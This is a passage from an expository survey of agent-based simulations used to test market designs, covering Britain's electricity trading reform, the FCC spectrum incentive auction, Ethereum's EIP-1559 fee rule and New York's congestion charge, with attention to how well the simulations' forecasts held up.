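| Ownership spread over more companies | −6.31 | −0.71 |
| More spare capacity | −1.36 | −1.08 |
| New trading rules | No significant effect | −4.00 |

Moving the date six months earlier attributes most of the fall in prices to the new rules instead of the plant sales. The rules could have lowered prices before they took effect. Companies can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects that undercutting the others will start a price war, and Evans and Green cite evidence that generators were doing this in the late 1990s. As the end of the Pool approached, rivals had less time to retaliate, so undercutting became worth the risk. Evans and Green lean towards this explanation, partly because it fits the data better, but they mention another for the same month.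 National Power and PowerGen finished selling plants in October 2000, and may have kept electricity prices up until then to get a good price for the plants.

Bower rejects the idea that NETA lowered prices before it took effect. He notes, among other evidence, that in February 2001 contracts for power in April cost £1 to £1.50 more than contracts for March, so traders did not expect prices to fall when the rules changed. But if the quiet cooperation had already collapsed in October 2000, both months came after the collapse, and comparing them would not show its effect. Bower also reports the opposing point that forward prices rose in September 2000, when the government postponed the start of NETA.

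Bower had warned against the reform as a co-author of the 1999 simulation, so his result supports his earlier advice. Green had also warned that NETA might not lower prices, but his later view goes against that warning, which gives it a little more weight. The evidence does not settle the matter, because the plant sales ended in the same few months that the new rules were approaching.

### Judging the price forecast

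Bower and Bunn forecast that, if the companies stayed the same, prices would be higher under the new rules than under the old ones. The 40 percent fall does not refute them, because nobody knows what prices would have been under the Pool in 2002. They said in 1999 that prices might fall anyway because of the plant sales, and that it would then be hard to tell which change had helped.

However, neither account of the fall supports the forecast. If Bower is right, the new rules made no difference, and if Evans and Green are right, they lowered prices. It is unclear why the forecast failed. The agents may have learned in an unrealistic way. Or the forecast may have been sound for the industry of 1999, when a few owners of coal plants had a lot of market power that the new rules could amplify, but no longer applied once those owners sold their plants. Running the model again with the ownership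 of March 2001 would help to separate these explanations. The same difficulty arises whenever a new rule is introduced alongside other changes.

### The Competition Commission inquiry

While NETA was in preparation, Ofgem wanted the larger generators to accept a licence condition that banned the abuse of market power. Six groups agreed and two refused, according to *AES and British Energy* (2000), a report by the Competition Commission, Britain's competition authority. The two were AES, with about 8 percent of the country's generating capacity, and British Energy, with about 12 percent, most of it nuclear. They argued that they could not significantly influence prices, and Ofgem referred the dispute to the Commission.

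*Evaluating individual market power in electricity markets via agent-based simulation* (Bunn and Oliveira, 2003) describes how the modellers adapted their simulation to study market power. It begins with a simple game about withholding, the practice of keeping plant idle to push up the price. For example, three generators, A, B and C, can each supply 40 units. Buyers need 100 units, and the highest permitted price is £100 per unit. Each unit costs A and B £10 to produce and costs C £20.

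A and B can supply only 80 units between them, so C can always sell 20 units at £100 and earn 20 × £80 = £1,600. To sell all 40 of its units, C would have to undercut A and B, and it would earn more than £1,600 that way only at a price above £60. A and B can therefore charge just under £60 without being undercut, and earn about £2,000 each.

Now suppose A withholds 10 units. C can sell 30 units at £100 and earn £2,400, so it will undercut its rivals only if they charge more than £80. A sells its 30 units at just under £80 and earns about £2,100, which is £100 more than before. B and C gain £800 each without doing anything. Withholding can raise A's profit, but its rivals get most of the benefit, and C charges the highest price although A caused the rise. The prices are also unstable, because if C charges £100, A and B are tempted to charge almost as much, and C will then undercut them. Bunn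 and Oliveira prove that the game has no equilibrium, which is part of their case for simulating the market.

In the full simulation, AES or British Energy, or both, held back almost 500 megawatts for the balancing mechanism. In the stronger versions they also closed a generating unit. The modellers ran each strategy 12 times at various levels of demand and compared the results with runs in which both companies offered all their capacity. They reported t-statistics. A t-statistic is the average difference divided by its uncertainty, and here a value above 2.2 counts as significant.

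| Who withholds and closes a unit | Forward price | AES's profit | British Energy's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 2.61 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| British Energy | 2.37 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Both | 3.55 | 2.29 | 3.04 |

Bunn and Oliveira concluded that the companies could profit significantly only by acting together, and that AES alone could not significantly influence the forward price. The second conclusion does not match the 2.61 in the table.

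The 12 runs do not show a gain in profits, but they are too few to rule one out. If the average gain and its spread stayed the same, four times as many runs would double every t-statistic, and AES's profit from acting alone would become significant. Each run also lasted only 50 days, with prices averaged over the last ten. In a separate check with ten longer runs, the price in an hour of high demand averaged £24.60 on day 50 and ranged from £18.60 to £34.10. By day 400 the average had fallen to £19.80 and the range had narrowed to about £5. Prices in the hour of highest demand never converged. Bunn and Oliveira add that their model may overstate how easily companies coordinate, because real demand and fuel costs keep changing.

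Ofgem's *The importance of the market abuse licence condition* (2000), its final submission to the inquiry, responded in particular to the simulation, which it called "the work of Professor Bunn and his colleagues". The Commission decided against Ofgem, which then had to remove the condition from the licences of the companies that had accepted it. Bower reports that the Commission cited the plant sales, the arrival of new gas stations, and the long contracts on which AES and British Energy had sold nearly all their output in advance. None of these reasons depends on the simulation, and it is unclear how much the simulation influenced the decision.

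Later events seemed to support the Commission's decision. By the spring of 2002, AES's two coal stations were in actual or technical default on their debts, and British Energy needed an emergency government loan later that year. Companies that could raise prices at will would have been unlikely to get into such trouble, though by then the market was also more competitive than the one the Commission had examined.

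### Withholding in the AMES market

In the English runs, the modellers decided which company would withhold and how much. In AMES, the simulated American market built by Tesfatsion's group, the generators had to discover withholding for themselves. They could withhold by reporting less capacity than they had, or by asking a price so high that the operator would leave some of their capacity unused. The group varied the share of demand that responded to price from none to all. They ran the market for 1,000 simulated days with generators that learned and again with generators that did not, so any difference between the two sets of runs came from learning.

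This design avoids the problem in England, where several changes happened at once. But the published price results come from a test grid with only five connection points, and several American regions had already adopted versions of the design, so the runs were not a forecast that later events could test. The runs also do not indicate how much withholding to expect in New England or the Midwest.

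## The United States broadcast incentive auction, 2016–2017

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US airwaves, bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile phone companies. Economists and computer scientists simulated the auction before, during and after it took place. They could copy most of its rules into a program, but they had to guess what each station was worth to its owner and how the owners would bid. The guess about bidding was more contentious, because an owner of several stations could profit by holding some back from the auction, much as an electricity company could profit by keeping power plants idle.

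### Buying, repacking and selling

Each American television station broadcasts on a channel 6 megahertz (MHz) wide. Phone companies wanted a continuous block of frequencies across the whole country, but the stations staying on the air were scattered over many channels. The FCC therefore ran a reverse auction to buy out some stations and moved the rest into the lower channels, a step called repacking. It then sold the cleared block in a forward auction. If the phone companies' bids did not cover the payments to the stations, the FCC lowered its clearing target, the amount of spectrum it aimed to free, and ran both auctions again.

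Repacking is hard because stations near each other cannot use the same channel, and some cannot use adjacent channels. About 2.3 million such restrictions applied at the final clearing target. No known method can always decide quickly whether a given set of stations will fit into the available channels.

### The descending clock

The reverse auction used a price clock that started at 900 and fell. It worked as follows:

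1. The FCC multiplies the clock price by each station's score to get that station's offer in dollars. The score rises with the number of people the station reaches and the number of restrictions it is involved in. The highest score was one million, so the highest opening offer was $900 million.
2. In each round the clock falls by 5 percent, or by 9 if that is more.
3. For each station, software checks whether it would still fit into the remaining channels beside the stations that have already left the auction. If not, the station "freezes": its price stops falling, and it sells at the last price its owner accepted.
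4. If the station does fit, its owner either accepts the lower offer or leaves the auction for good, with a guaranteed channel and no payment.
5. The auction ends when every station has frozen or left.

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three stations, here called A, B and C. They are worth 100, 300 and 500 to their owners, each has a score of 1, and only one channel remains. As the clock falls from 900, all three stay in until it reaches 500, when C leaves and takes the channel. A and B no longer fit, so their prices freeze. The FCC buys both for 500 each, or 1,000 in total, and these are the two stations worth least to their owners.

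If the three stations have different owners, each owner's best strategy is to stay in while the offer exceeds the station's value and then leave. If B's owner left at 600, B would keep broadcasting and its owner would miss a profit of 200. If C's owner stayed in below 500, B would leave at 300, and C would freeze and sell for 200 less than it is worth. An owner never gains by leaving too early or too late, whatever the others do, so owners don't need to know anything about each other.

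### Simulations before the auction

While the FCC was still considering the rules, *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions* (Kearns and Dworkin, 2014) simulated only the repacking, to estimate how many stations would have to go off the air to meet each clearing target. The simulated stations had no values and received no offers. In the simplest version, a simulated coin toss decided whether each station took part.

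The FCC also ran its own simulations to check the design but published few of them. It gave repacking problems from those runs to the team building its checking software, as Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) report in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*. In 2015 the economist Peter Cramton and colleagues used simulations to lobby for rule changes, including the removal of a feature called dynamic reserve pricing. The FCC dropped that feature, according to Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023) in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, but they do not say whether the simulations were the reason.

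That paper, by Neil Newman, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, is the most detailed simulation of the reverse auction. *Management Science* published it in 2024, years too late to affect the rules. Newman and Leyton-Brown had helped build the FCC's checking software, so they were partly judging their own work.

### The New York study

The same four researchers had begun with a smaller study. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2018) compared the clock auction with the theoretical Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which always buys the stations with the lowest total value. Several days of computing were not enough to find those stations for the whole country, so the study used 218 stations in and around New York, with five sets of simulated values.

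When every station had the same score, the clock auction bought stations worth only 5 percent more, on average, than the lowest possible total. Using the FCC's scores instead cut the cost by 31 percent and raised the value of the stations bought by about 2 percent. The checking software had a larger effect on cost. Replacing it with a crude program that looks for a free channel without moving any other station made the auctions cost 1.73 times as much.

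### The national study

The later study covers 1,813 stations and draws their values from two models. The first, which Doraszelski and colleagues built from industry data, values each station at the higher of its worth as a business and the worth of its licence and tower alone. The second uses the actual bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. If an owner accepted $21 million and then refused $20 million, the station is presumably worth between those amounts. The team used such limits to estimate the distribution of value per person, then gave each simulated station a random draw from it, multiplied by the population the station reaches.

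Simulated owners take the most profitable offer at current prices and never learn, unlike the generators in the English models. The team drew 50 sets of values for most experiments and ran each set under both versions of a rule, so only the rule differed. It measured the cost (the total paid to stations) and the value lost (what the stations' owners gave up).

The FCC bought out stations in the UHF band, which it wanted to clear. It also let UHF stations take a smaller payment to move to the less desirable VHF band, and paid some VHF stations to make room. The table shows the average effects of buying out only UHF stations instead, and of two other changes.

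| Comparison | Cost, industry data | Cost, released bids | Value lost, industry data | Value lost, released bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF band only, against both bands | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Four clearing targets in turn, against starting at the last | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |
| Equal scores, against the FCC's scores | nearly +50% | −12% | +25% | −6% |

Scoring was politically contentious because it lowered the offers to stations with small audiences. The simulations do not settle the dispute, since the FCC's scores save a lot of money under one model of station values and waste some under the other. The large saving in the New York study came from the model based on industry data, so it is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

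The comparison of checking software gave the most consistent result. Auctions cost between 22 and 45 percent more on average with the best ready-made alternative, used with its standard settings, than with the FCC's software. The FCC's software did better on both measures in every simulation.

Working through several targets worsens the result because a station that leaves the auction keeps its guaranteed channel. Stations that leave while the FCC is pursuing a high target can block better arrangements after it moves to a lower one. Newman and colleagues suggest holding the phone companies' auction first and stopping the purchases as soon as their cost exceeds what the companies have offered. In simulations limited to the UHF band, this came within about 1 percent of an auction that started at the right target.

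### What the result can confirm

The real auction began on 29 March 2016 and needed four stages.

| Stage | Clearing target (MHz) | Payments the stations required ($ billion) | Phone companies' offers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

Of 2,194 eligible stations, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a lower band. After other costs, more than $7 billion remained for the Treasury. First-stage payments passed $50 billion in the first round, so the early stopping rule would have ended that stage immediately and saved about a month.

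The result confirms that a clock auction can work on this scale, although the FCC sometimes had to pause it because the software had not finished in time. The FCC ran only one design, so nobody knows what equal scores or a single target would have cost, and the result cannot confirm any figure in the table of comparisons. The real bill of $10.1 billion does not test the simulated effects either, because they are ratios of one simulated cost to another.

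The auction's results allow some checks on the simulations' inputs. When station values come from industry data, almost all UHF stations take part in the simulation, but only 64 percent did in the real auction. When the values come from the released bids, the simulated figure is 60 percent, but the team had fitted that model to the same bids. Doraszelski and colleagues compared their estimated values with the prices at which stations left the auction. For commercial stations whose owners had no others, the estimates matched those prices fairly well on average, but individual errors were large. They valued KCBS, a Los Angeles station, at about $3.3 billion, and its owner dropped out at $205 million.

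The thesis *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* tested the other half of the auction, the forward auction, with automated bidders and human subjects. The FCC had shortened its usual format by grouping similar licences. The new format needed fewer rounds in the simulations, but it consistently reduced efficiency and revenue with both kinds of bidder.

### Owners of several stations

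Suppose one company owns both A and B in the three-station example. If it bids honestly, it sells both at 500, for a profit of 400 on A and 200 on B. If it instead refuses the opening offer for B, B takes the only channel, and the prices for A and C freeze at 900. The company then earns 800 on A, which is 200 more than it earned by selling both, and it keeps B. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 for the same number of stations, and one of them is C, the most valuable of the three. C's owner gains 400 without changing its own bidding.

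In general, withholding B pays when

$$(900 - s)\,q_A > s\,q_B - v_B,$$

where *s* is the clock price at which C would leave, *q* stands for a station's score and *v* for its value. The left side is the extra payment for A, and the right side is the profit given up on B. In the example this is 400 against 200. The best station to withhold is therefore one with a low score and a fairly high value.

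Many owners could have tried this. Doraszelski and colleagues count 202 local markets, and in 124 of them at least one owner had two or more stations. They simulated each market with 100 sets of values, let every owner of several stations either bid honestly or withhold some of them, and searched for equilibria. Withholding raised total payments by 42.4 percent at the 126 MHz target and by 13.5 percent at the final one. A few withheld stations were enough to cause these increases. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as owners of several.

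These estimates are uncertain. An earlier working paper by Doraszelski and colleagues put the increase between 7.0 and 20.7 percent. The simulated payments fell well short of the real ones. The team attributes much of the gap to two assumptions, that every eligible station takes part and that owners do not coordinate bids across markets, and says both make its estimates conservative. Errors in the station values could also have contributed.

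Before the auction, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold 19 of them to the FCC for about $1.1 billion, and soon afterwards sold another 26 elsewhere at a loss. These sales are consistent with a plan to withhold cheap stations to raise the price of the others, but also with the simpler explanation that the FCC no longer needed those stations once it had cut its target. The three firms held only 4 percent of the stations that belonged to chains, so long-established owners had most of the opportunity to use such a strategy.

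Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule that would stop owners from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to earn much. In their simulations, the rule removed between 71 and 89 percent of the increase.

Newman and colleagues treat every station as a separate bidder, although they accept that honest bidding is obviously the best strategy only for owners of a single station. They point out that the rival simulations are regional, with at most 8 percent of UHF stations in each, and that these simulations skip some repacking checks to save time. Neither point answers the objection that owners of several stations may not bid honestly. Doraszelski and colleagues had also tested the effect of skipping the checks and found that it changed payments only modestly.

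The objection also affects the comparison of designs. Whether withholding is profitable depends partly on the stations' scores, so a new scoring rule would change which owners gain from it, and a simulation without withholding misses that effect. The values inferred from the released bids may also be wrong. If an owner withheld a station to raise the price of another, the refusal would lead the model to assign the withheld station a very high value.

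### Inferring values from Canadian bids

In *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) also infer values from bids, but separately for each company. They studied Canada's 2023 auction of mobile licences in the 3800 MHz band, which raised 2.16 billion Canadian dollars. The government was selling, so it used a rising clock. In each round, companies said how many blocks of spectrum they wanted in each area, and the price went up wherever demand exceeded supply.

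The method assumes that in every round a company chooses the set of licences that gives it the most profit at current prices, without considering later rounds. If it wants three blocks at a price of 10 and two at a price of 12, the third block must be worth between 10 and 12 to it. A linear program finds the lowest values that satisfy thousands of such limits, which in this example would be 10 for the third block. Companies sometimes cut their demand and later raised it again, which contradicts the assumption, so the team smoothed out those reversals first.

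When the team reran the auction with these values, four of the five companies it examined won exactly the licences they had won in reality, and the fifth came close. Revenue was 6 percent too low, as expected from a method that picks the lowest possible values. For a 2021 auction, the same procedure gave revenue 10 percent too low. Each auction supplied both the values and the results to match, so these tests are calibration rather than validation. The team admits that this is close to overfitting, but argues that it does not need to predict other auctions because it wants to study only this one.

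It then changed the rules so that companies could choose a low, medium or high commitment to build networks quickly, and prices rose less often for the higher commitments. The team estimated building costs from records of existing towers. In the simulations, 3.3 million more people gained coverage within five years, and revenue was about 16 percent lower than in a simulation of the ordinary auction with the same five companies.

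In the paper's results, the lost revenue exceeds the extra cost of building under all four sets of cost assumptions, although the introduction describes it as smaller. Revenue falls by $218 million to $255 million, while the extra building costs $134 million to $169 million. The coverage figure depends on more than the inferred values, because no company in 2023 faced a choice between levels of commitment. The simulated companies also look only at the current round, so they would not discover any way to exploit the new rule.

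## Ethereum's transaction fee rule, 2021

A spectrum auction runs once, so its result can test only a few forecasts. Ethereum, a public blockchain, sets a new price for transactions about every 13 seconds, and anyone can look up past prices. In August 2021 it replaced an auction with a formula that raises or lowers the price according to demand. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, had simulated the formula with artificial users and forecast that the price would settle quickly. In calm periods the price was fairly steady, but the volume of transactions swung between almost nothing and the maximum.

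### What a transaction fee pays for

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no central operator. Ethereum's users can send one another its currency, ether, and run small programs that hold money and make payments automatically. Every computer that maintains the ledger has to repeat this work, so the software limits how much fits into a block, the batch of transactions added to the ledger together. Work is measured in gas. A simple transfer uses 21,000 gas, and in late 2020 a block could hold 12.5 million, enough for about 600 transfers. Fees ration this space and make it expensive to flood the network with junk transactions. Users pay for each unit of gas in gwei, or billionths of an ether. At 100 gwei, a transfer cost 0.0021 ether, or $1.26 when an ether was worth $600.

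Until 2021, users bid a fee for each transaction and paid it if the transaction got into a block. Miners, the operators who assembled blocks at the time, usually took the highest bids. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, compares this to buying a house against rival buyers. The right offer depends on what the others offer, so any bid may look too high or too low afterwards. Shopping on Amazon is easier because buyers only decide whether to accept a posted price.

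This guesswork made prices vary widely within a block. In their 2020 extended abstract *Ethereum's Transaction Fee Market Reform of EIP 1559*, Monnot, Hum and colleagues examined one week of that September and found that in more than a quarter of blocks, the highest price was over 12 times the lowest. Charging winners the highest losing bid would not have helped, because a miner could add fake transactions to raise that bid.

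### The new rule

The reform took its name, EIP-1559, from its number in the list of Ethereum Improvement Proposals. It sets a base fee per unit of gas that every transaction in a block must pay. It also doubled the maximum size of a block and made the old maximum the target. After each block, the software calculates the next base fee:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g_t - T}{T}\right),$$

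where *b* is the base fee, *g* the gas used in the block and *T* the target. A block can use anything from 0 to 2*T*, so the fee changes by at most one-eighth in either direction.

Suppose the base fee is 64 gwei. A full block raises it to 64 × 9/8 = 72, and an empty block after that lowers it to 72 × 7/8 = 63. The two blocks use the target amount of gas on average, but the fee ends up 1/64 lower because the cut applies to a larger number than the rise did.

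Users can add a tip for the miner and set a cap on the total. With a base fee of 100, a tip of 4 and a cap of 200, a user pays 104. The miner receives the tip, and the software destroys the base fee. If miners kept the base fee, they could privately refund part of it to favoured users, which would in effect restore the old auction.

### Simulated users

Barnabé Monnot of the Ethereum Foundation built the simulations with a program library called abm1559. In the basic version, each round produces one block:

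1. A random number of users arrives, 2,000 on average. Each has a value for the transaction, drawn evenly from 0 to 20 gwei per unit of gas, and a cost of waiting, drawn evenly from 0 to 1 gwei per block.
2. Each user subtracts the fee and the cost of waiting five blocks from that value, and sends the transaction only if something is left.
3. A single honest miner fills the block with the best-paying transactions, up to 952.
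4. The formula sets the next base fee.

The base fee started at 1 gwei, climbed to about 11.8 and stayed there. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Five blocks of waiting cost the average user 2.5 gwei, so the share of users willing to pay a total price *p* is (17.5 − *p*)/20. The target is 476 transactions out of 2,000 users, so

$$\frac{17.5 - p}{20} = \frac{476}{2000}, \quad\text{which gives } p = 12.74.$$

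Every user tipped 1 gwei, which left a base fee of 11.74 gwei. When Monnot suddenly tripled the number of arriving users, the base fee rose to a new steady level at which only the 8 percent willing to pay the most had their transactions included.

Further versions of the simulation dropped some of the simple assumptions. Strategic users raised their tips when blocks were full, but the base fee still settled at the same level. Other users kept bidding the old way, which the software would allow during a transition. The software would treat an old-style bid as both cap and tip, so a user who bid 100 when the base fee was 40 would pay 100, while a new-style user with a tip of 1 would pay 41. The old-style users based their bids on recent prices. Half aimed for the median, others aimed higher, and a few were bots chasing quick profits at almost any price. In a mixed population, users of every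 type got into blocks once the base fee had settled.

Monnot and colleagues concluded that the base fee "quickly settles to a stationary level", although they said they did not yet understand its convergence well. They proved only that, in a simplified market with no randomness, the fee would end up within one-eighth of its steady level.

### Forecasts from theory

Roughgarden's report of December 2020 used game theory instead of simulation. He expected average fees to stay about as high as before, because they depend on demand for limited space. He expected the reform to make fees less variable, shorten some users' waits and make it easy to choose a bid. Except when demand was rising fast, a user would set the cap at what the transaction was worth to them and add a small tip. He also called the formula for adjusting the fee "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended changing it over time.

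Two months later, some of the researchers who had predicted a steady fee revised their view. In *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021), Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues proved that if the fee moves too far after each block, it may never settle and can become chaotic. It would stay within a limited range, but blocks could swing between full and empty. New simulations with abm1559-style users produced periods of this instability. They were more frequent when demand was noisier or initially higher, and when the network kept unsuccessful transactions waiting longer. This better forecast came six months before the launch, but the maximum step stayed at one-eighth.

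### After the launch

The rule took effect on 5 August 2021, and *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) studied the blocks up to 23 August. Several of the researchers, including Monnot, had worked on the forecasts, so they were partly judging their own work. The average block was 52.3 percent full, close to the target of 50. But 24.4 percent of blocks were more than 95 percent full, and the average implies that a similar share were almost empty. In one calm stretch of about an hour and a half, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei while blocks swung from empty to full and back.

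The formula was also slow to respond to sudden demand. On 14 August, during what was probably a sale of digital collectibles, the average price rose from 41 to 1,360 gwei within two blocks. The base fee would have needed 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to rise that far. Until the base fee catches up, users compete through tips, much as they did in the old auction. One miner earned 45.6 ether from a single block, compared with the usual figure of about 2.

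Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently tested Roughgarden's forecasts in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* by comparing the two weeks before the launch with the second half of August.

| Roughgarden's forecast | Result in August 2021 |
|---|---|
| Average fees will not fall much | Little change at first, then a rise of unclear cause |
| Some users will wait less | Median wait down from 16.9 to 10.4 seconds |
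| Choosing a bid will be easier | Caps usually well above the price paid, tips mostly under 10 gwei |
| Destroying fees will slow the growth in the supply of ether | Over 180,000 ether destroyed by 3 September |

The evidence on price variation is less clear. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between high and low prices within a block as a share of the median price. The gap rose from 0.26 to 0.34 just after the launch, but their statistical model implies that it would fall to 0.10 if everyone adopted the new way of bidding. By November, between 40 and 60 percent of transactions used it, and at that level the model gives a gap of 0.20 to 0.24, a modest improvement on the 0.26 before the launch. Larger blocks, which could fit more transactions at busy moments, may also have helped shorten waits.

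The effects on security were small. Larger blocks take longer to travel through the network, which makes two miners more likely to produce rival blocks at the same time, and the rate of such forks rose by about 3 percent. Miners also came to depend more on profits from choosing the order of transactions, which rose from about 15 percent of their income, excluding the fixed reward for each block, before the launch to about 30 percent afterwards.

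Reijsbergen and colleagues feared that swings in block size would cause problems for users. Liu and colleagues disagree because prices within a block became more similar as people adopted the new bids. Both can be right, since uneven blocks mostly burden miners, whose income fluctuates, and the computers that must process several full blocks in a row.

### Why the simulated market was too calm

The first simulations predicted the base fee roughly correctly but got block sizes wrong, most likely because the simulated users were not sensitive enough to the fee. If the base fee is 1 percent above its steady level and each 1 percent increase in the fee cuts demand by λ percent, the block is λ percent below target and the formula lowers the fee by λ/8 percent. The remaining error is 1 − λ/8 percent, which shrinks in size from block to block only if λ is below 16.

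In Monnot's basic simulation, λ was about 2.5 because he spread users' values evenly over a wide range. Each block removed almost a third of the error without overshooting. Even after arrivals tripled, λ was only about 7.5. For the real network, *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates between 9.09 and 16.29, with 12.45 as the preferred figure. At 12.45, a fee that is 1 percent too high is 0.56 percent too low after the next block. Errors still die out, but the fee keeps overshooting, and every new disturbance starts the overshooting again. At 16.29, the errors grow with each block.

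How full blocks are can vary widely even when the base fee is steady. At a sensitivity of 12.45, a base fee about 8 percent too low fills a block, and one about 8 percent too high nearly empties it. In the simulation, the fee would have had to be 40 percent too low to fill a block.

Real users are so sensitive partly because their bids bunch around the going price. After the launch, Reijsbergen and colleagues built a simulation in which 11 out of 12 users had values near three-quarters of the recent average price and the rest were spread over a long upper tail. With the real formula, 23.2 percent of the simulated blocks were nearly full, close to the real 24.4 percent. They had chosen the values to resemble the data, so the match is calibration, not validation. Zhou and colleagues criticise the models that predicted chaos for assuming that users' values are nearly identical, so that a tiny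 change in the fee lets in everyone or no one, which exaggerates the swings.

The simulated demand was also too regular. When blocks come at fixed intervals, an average of 2,000 arrivals per block typically varies by only about 45, or 2 percent. In 2021 miners found blocks at random times, so one block might come seconds after the last and the next might take much longer, with many more transactions waiting. Demand also changes over the day. *Intraday Gas Fee Heterogeneity on Ethereum* (2026) attributes higher fees in business hours to bursts of speculative trading. It is unclear how much of the swinging came from irregular demand and how much from users' sensitivity to the fee, and the two reinforce each other.

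### Changes to the rule since 2021

Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed a variable step. It grows by 0.025 if the last eight blocks were on average less than a quarter full or more than three-quarters full, and otherwise shrinks by 5 percent. They compared this with fixed steps in simulations of the whole period after the launch.

| Step | Average block, % full | Blocks more than 95% full |
|---|---|---|
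| Real blocks, one-eighth | 52.3 | 24.4% |
| Simulated, one-sixteenth | 50.5 | 18.6% |
| Simulated, one-eighth | 51.0 | 23.2% |
| Simulated, one-quarter | 52.0 | 26.4% |
| Simulated, variable | 50.1 | 4.7% |

The variable step did far better, but the simulated miners and users did not try to exploit it, and a more responsive fee might be easier to manipulate. Ethereum still uses a fixed step of one-eighth.

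Blocks also run slightly over target because a full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee 1/64 lower. If every block is either full or empty, 53.13 percent of them must be full to keep the fee from drifting towards zero, which puts the average block 6.27 percent above target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, proved that the average can't exceed the target by more than this, even if the fee never settles. The actual excess was about 2.9 percent until September 2022, when Ethereum replaced mining with a system that produces blocks at regular intervals, and about 2.0 percent afterwards. This fall is consistent with irregular timing having contributed to the swings. An exponential version of the formula, which multiplies the fee by 9/8 after a full block and divides it by 9/8 after an empty one, would remove the excess.

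Many other networks have adopted variants, including Arbitrum, Base and Avalanche. Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026), in *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, report that Ethereum uses a close approximation of the exponential formula for a separate market in bulk data, and plans to meter the growth of its stored records separately. To choose the step without guessing how users will behave, they calculate the cheapest way to exceed a usage limit over, say, 30 days, and set the formula so that even this would be prohibitively expensive.

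Zhou and colleagues simulated networks of linked blockchains, where a transaction begins on one chain and finishes later on another, so each chain's fee formula reacts partly to old demand. The delay cut the range of safe steps by up to 84.8 percent, and with Ethereum's step more than half of all blocks were full. Two chains in the Cosmos network, Cosmos Hub and Osmosis, already use steps beyond the simulated limit. Neither has shown the swings seen in the simulation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to weak demand, so the forecast has yet to be tested in a busy period.

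Ethereum's researchers also use agent-based simulation to study proposals beyond the fee. Stichler (2024), in *Galaxy Era*, tested ways of selling "execution tickets", which would give their holders a chance to assemble future blocks. In over 300 runs, auctions captured more of the value of that right for the network than EIP-1559-style pricing did, and a second-price auction looked most promising. However, the simulated buyers ignored one another's bids, so the runs could not test whether real buyers would game the sale.

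## The New York congestion charge, 2025

On 5 January 2025 New York began to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan. Unlike Ethereum's fee, which resets with every block, the charge follows a fixed schedule until the end of 2027, so its designers had to estimate beforehand how drivers would respond. Forecasts came from a spreadsheet, the region's official travel model and an agent-based simulation of 320,000 people planning their day. In the first year traffic fell slightly less than officially forecast, and revenue was slightly higher than forecast. The simulation had modelled a much higher toll, so these results test it only loosely.

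### A tax on delay

A driver who joins a crowded road spends her own time and fuel but is not charged for the delay she causes other drivers. Suppose her car slows each of 1,000 other drivers by two seconds. Together they lose about 33 minutes, which is worth $16 if they value an hour at $29. A tax of that size would keep her off the road unless the trip was worth at least its total cost to her and the other drivers. Unlike an income tax, which discourages work as a side effect, this tax is meant to discourage some driving. An ideal tax would vary by street and by minute, but cities settle for something simpler, usually a set price for crossing a line around the centre.

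New York's congestion charge covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway. Car drivers pay at most once a day. The charge is $9 in the daytime, which starts at 5 a.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. at weekends and always ends at 9 p.m., and $2.25 overnight. Truck drivers pay $14.40 or $21.60 in the daytime. Passengers pay 75 cents per taxi ride and $1.50 per Uber or Lyft ride.

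The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, collects the toll and spends the money on public transport. In March 2024 it adopted a daytime toll of $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused the programme before it began. The programme returned that November with a $9 toll, due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

### How MATSim works

MATSim, short for Multi-Agent Transport Simulation, is an open-source program in which each agent is a traveller with a plan for one day, such as driving to work at 7.30, shopping at 5 and going home. It works as follows:

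1. The modeller creates a synthetic population, meaning artificial people whose ages, jobs and households match census statistics, and gives each of them a daily plan taken from travel surveys.
2. The program runs everyone's plans on the same network. Each road is a queue. A car spends at least the uncongested travel time on it and can leave only when the cars ahead have gone and the next road has room, so a jam can spread backwards.
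3. Each plan gets a score. Time spent at home, work or school adds points, while travelling, paying and arriving late take them away.
4. The program picks some agents at random and changes their route, departure time or means of transport. The others choose among plans they have already tried.
5. The day repeats until the scores settle.

This is an evolutionary procedure of the kind described earlier, except that each agent has its own small stock of competing plans. The chance that an agent chooses plan *i* depends on the plan's score *S*:

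$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

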